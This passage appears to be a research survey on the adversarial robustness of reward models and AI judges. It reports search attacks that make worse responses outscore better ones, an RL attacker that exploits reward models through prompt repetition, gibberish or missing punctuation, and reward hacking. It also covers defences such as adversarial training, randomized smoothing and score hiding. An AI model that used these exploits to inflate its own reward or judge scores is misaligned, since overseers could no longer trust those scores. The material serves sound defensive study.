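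Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did run a search against this kind of training. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model and took 100 prompts, each with one preferred and three rejected responses, that every version ranked correctly. The search tried to edit each rejected response until it outscored the preferred one, with up to 256 candidates per step and up to 512 steps. Some searches used typos and shuffled words, some used the gradient to choose new words, and some used plausible words suggested by a language model.

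The table gives the share of rejected responses for which the search succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed search counts as 512 steps.

| Training | Typos and shuffled words | Gradient-chosen words | Plausible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Consistent scores for paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) |
| Typos and shuffled words | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
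| Gradient-chosen words | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Training for consistent scores barely changed how often the search succeeded, although the search needed about a quarter more steps. Taken together, this result and that of Wu and colleagues resemble the effect of noise training on image classifiers, which became much better at handling random damage but only slightly better at resisting a search. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different models, data and penalty strengths.

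The edits also did not have to keep the meaning, and a response may be unreadable after a hundred random typos. This differs from a test with paraphrases, but garbling a worse response still should not make the reward model rate it as the better one. When the edits swapped in plausible words, some of the swaps may have improved the response, so the success rates in the last column could include some correct verdicts.

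### Training on what a search finds

The bottom three rows of the table are forms of adversarial training. For each response, the trainer made one edit of the kind named and penalised the reward model if the score went up. The combined version mixed both kinds of edit with inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal word vectors. The first two searches needed almost three times as many steps against it, but they still succeeded against more than 60% of the responses, and the search with plausible words succeeded against 97%.

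Combined training worked much better against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a preferred response raised the ordinary model's score for it 2.33% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the model with combined training. Training only on typos or only on gradient-chosen words left that rate near 2%, so most of the protection came from training on inserted sentences.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the kind of edit matters in text classifiers too. They trained one set of models on misspellings chosen to fool the classifier and another on TextFooler's synonym swaps, then attacked both sets with TextFooler.

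| Accuracy under TextFooler | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on four times as many misspelled examples brought no further improvement. Training on TextFooler's swaps also helped against PWWS, a different attack that uses synonyms. In this experiment, the kind of change in the training examples mattered more than the number of examples. Because many TextFooler swaps change the meaning, some of the answers still counted as errors may be correct for the altered texts.

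A search can also generate whole responses instead of editing existing ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker received a high reward when the target reward model scored its response above an ordinary answer and a second reward model scored the same response very low. They took this disagreement as a sign that the response was bad, so no person had to label it.

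The attack worked on three leading reward models, and each had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. A chatbot trained with the new reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more bad responses made the chatbot worse, perhaps because the responses resembled each other.

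This training reduces the harm from an optimizer that writes bad answers, which is a pressing problem for reward models. It does not directly address rewrites that keep the meaning, because a faithful paraphrase is about as good as its original and so would not count as one of these bad answers.

### Training on what should matter

A judge trained only to ignore changes may also ignore those that should affect its score. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to train a reward model to respond to those changes and ignore the rest. A language model listed the qualities that should decide the score, such as factual accuracy, and rewrote answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model had to rank each such pair correctly. It was also trained to call a tie when two answers were paired with an unrelated question, since neither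 was then useful. To do this, it had to disregard differences in length, style and polish.

The resulting model did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 reWordBench transformations, even though its training included none of them. But its average accuracy was still about 20% lower on the transformed inputs than on the original benchmark. The next best method's accuracy was 21.5% lower.

This reward model's advantage over an ordinary one grew when both had more responses to choose from. With four responses to each prompt, another language model judged its choice better than the ordinary model's in 28% of cases and worse in 14%. With 32 responses, the figures were 45% and 22%. The remaining cases were ties. A reward model that was better only on average would be more likely to lose its advantage as the number of responses grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual ones. However,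 the responses came from ordinary sampling, not from an attacker that learned from the scores.

*HARVE* (2026) describes a repair that needs no further training. A typical reward model multiplies a long list of internal numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to get a score. HARVE compares those numbers for good answers and for matched answers that exploit the model, finds the directions in which they differ, and removes the part of the weights that points along them. On a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs, this made eight reward models more resistant to such exploits and worked better than fine-tuning. HARVE can only remove directions that the examples reveal, so a new search might find exploits that use other directions.

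### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger judges' verdicts are mostly steadier when the text contains typos, but larger judges are not clearly safer against a search for the worst rewrite. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. Inserted sentences raised the score more often the larger the model was.

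Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker with only 8 billion parameters that beat much larger reward models. Human raters agreed that its high-scoring response was worse than an ordinary one in 100% of cases for the 27-billion-parameter target, 83% for the 70-billion and 79% for the 340-billion. Fifty cases per target are too few to distinguish the last two figures, and the targets also differed in their training.

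The evidence on longer reasoning is indirect. Bukharin and colleagues also showed the attacker's responses to the language models DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and Llama 405B, which does not. They counted a response as worse only if the model rated it worse whichever of the two answers came first. On attacks against the 70-billion-parameter target, DeepSeek-R1 identified the bad response 71% of the time and Llama 24%. On attacks against the other two targets, Llama did as well as DeepSeek-R1 or slightly better.

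Even the one large difference is hard to attribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also rated 27% to 56% of TextFooler's rewrites as worse than the originals, compared with 13% to 20% for human raters, so it may just be stricter about altered text. The attacker had also optimized its responses against other models. A fair test would run the search against the reasoning judge, with both short and long reasoning.

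### Voting over noisy pictures

Voting can turn good average performance into a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard version for images, called randomized smoothing, in which the classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label becomes the verdict.

Suppose that a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance *t*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud partly overlaps the old one. The worst arrangement for the vote is one in which every copy with another label lies beyond a plane, directly in the attacker's path. Even then, the winning label's share after the move is at least

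$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

The verdict stands as long as this is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.1 and 99% agreement, the radius is 0.23, so no change shorter than 0.23 can alter the vote. The flat-boundary formula also gave 0.23, but as the distance at which an error probably lay, roughly, when the error rate in noise was 1%.

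The two results are compatible because they describe different classifiers. An unvoted classifier may have errors much closer than 0.23, as with the panda picture that became an "indri" at a distance of 0.024. If 99% of the noisy copies of that picture at σ = 0.08 were labelled "panda", no change shorter than 0.19 could alter the vote, so voting would remove the nearby "indri" error. If the boundary is flat, though, the voted and unvoted classifiers have the same boundary, and voting only adds a proof that no shorter change can alter the label.

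The guarantee is small by the usual standards. A radius of 0.23 covers changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by one brightness step, whereas the standard test allows attackers eight. More noise would give a larger radius, but the classifier must be accurate in that noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise up to σ = 0.15, and it classified only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures correctly, compared with 95% of the clean ones for an ordinary network.

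Adding votes increases the certified radius slowly. The developer has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 97% with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.19 at σ = 0.1. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 0.34, less than twice as large for 100 times as many calls.

### Voting over word swaps

The text version uses random word swaps instead of noise. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets an attacker replace any or all words in a review with synonyms from a fixed table. Its defence makes many random versions of the input text, replacing each word with one from a set of up to 100 related words, and takes the label the classifier gives most often. The defence needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with models that take pieces of words as input, which the interval method of Jia and colleagues cannot handle.

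The guarantee again depends on overlap. Let *oᵢ* be the smallest share of the replacement set of word *i* that also belongs to the set of one of its synonyms. If the attacker swaps every word, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

$$q=1-\prod_i o_i.$$

The verdict is safe if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than 2*q*, because the winner could lose up to *q* and the runner-up could gain up to *q*. Suppose the vote is 95% to 5%, a lead of 0.90. If ten words each have an overlap of 95%, *q* is 0.40, so 2*q* is 0.80 and the verdict is safe. With twenty such words, *q* is 0.64, so 2*q* is 1.28 and the verdict is no longer guaranteed.

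Long reviews can still pass, because many words have no synonyms in the table and so can't be swapped. Others belong to small groups whose members all share the same set of replacements, so swapping one member for another doesn't change the vote.

An ordinary BERT classifier labeled 91% of film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. With voting, Ye and colleagues could guarantee the right label for 87.35% of reviews, whatever combination of listed synonyms the attacker chose. On Amazon reviews, a smaller network with voting had a guaranteed accuracy of 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the interval method.

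Replacement sets can be too small or too large. For a small network tested on film reviews, guaranteed accuracy was 65.6% with sets of 20 words, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. Small sets overlap too little. Very large ones include words that are only distantly related, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.5%.

This defence would have three further problems for an AI judge. A vote over 1,000 versions of a text takes 1,000 calls to the judge instead of one. The judge must also be accurate on texts in which random relatives have replaced many of the words. A film review may still sound favourable after those replacements, but a proof or a set of dosage instructions may no longer be correct. Finally, the guarantee covers only swaps from the table, not a rewrite that reorders a sentence, splits it in two or uses a phrase in place of a word.

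A developer could instead have a language model paraphrase each answer several times and let the judge vote on the paraphrases. The same reasoning about overlap would apply in principle. If two wordings of an answer led to the same mixture of paraphrases, the vote would not depend on which wording the judge received. But no one can calculate the smallest overlap across all wordings of an answer, so the vote offers no guarantee against the worst rewrite. An attacker could also search for a wording whose paraphrases mislead the judge.

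Voting among different judges has the same weakness. Bukharin and colleagues report that, in earlier work, combining several reward models slowed but did not prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing better work. Judges share some errors. Much of the gain from Kaneko's selected abstracts carried over to other AI reviewers, so a panel would have removed only part of it. Running the same judge repeatedly on the same text helps even less, because averaging the scores reduces the noise but leaves the effect of the wording.

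### Protections that only hinder the search

Several published defences for image classifiers made the search for errors fail without removing the errors. One reduced the number of brightness levels in the picture before it reached the network. Rounding then usually erased a very small change to a pixel, so the gradient was zero and the search had no direction to follow. Others compressed the picture, removed noise from it, or resized it at random.

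Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that such defences fail against attacks designed for them, because the classifier's errors are still there. To get past rounding, for example, an attacker can calculate the direction of each step as if the rounding were absent.

Ford and colleagues found that such defences did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise. A tester can check for this warning sign in minutes without running an attack, but the same check would have wrongly cast doubt on the adversarially trained MNIST network.

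Judges can also have protections that only make harmful rewrites harder to find. A developer might return only the judge's verdict and not its score, round the score to a few grades, or add randomness to it. A search then gets less information from each call, but every harmful rewrite still works for anyone who finds it, perhaps by searching against a similar judge.

A quick test with random rewrites could expose some false claims about judges. The logic is simpler than for images, with no equivalent of the MNIST exception. When the random rewrites come from the same set that a claim covers, the worst-case flip rate cannot be lower than the average one. If a developer claims that paraphrasing can flip at most 5% of a judge's verdicts, and a single random paraphrase of each item flips 8% after allowing for noise and invalid paraphrases, the claim is false.

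However, the check can refute few claims because average flip rates are often low. The trained classifier in Gao's audit withstood nearly all the preset additions but not the gradient search, so its low flip rate on preset changes would have been consistent with almost any claim about the worst case. An unchanged average also wouldn't prove that a protection is worthless, since the flips may now be concentrated in fewer items. Testing 50 random paraphrases of each item, with 50 repeats of the original as the baseline, would refute more claims and still take less computation than many searches.

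Tamber and colleagues provide some evidence that quick tests give similar results to slow ones. They measured how often a single edit raised a text's score, and the results broadly agreed with those of the full search. Combined training did well on both tests, and training on paraphrases generally did little for either. But all their methods were meant to change what the model had learned. The two tests' results might differ more for a protection that only hides the score, or for one that the developer had tuned on the quick test.

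The search for the worst rewrite also needs checking. Tamber and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained search engine model with two budgets, one allowing 16 times as many candidates as the other. The training appeared to reduce the attack's success much more with the smaller budget. A tester can therefore raise the budget until the success rate stops rising, and can also drop the requirement that rewrites keep the original meaning. Without that requirement, the search should flip nearly every verdict. If it does not, its failures on faithful rewrites are weak evidence that the judge is robust. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained have passed only part of such a test, because the attack that stopped working after two rounds was the one that had supplied their training examples.
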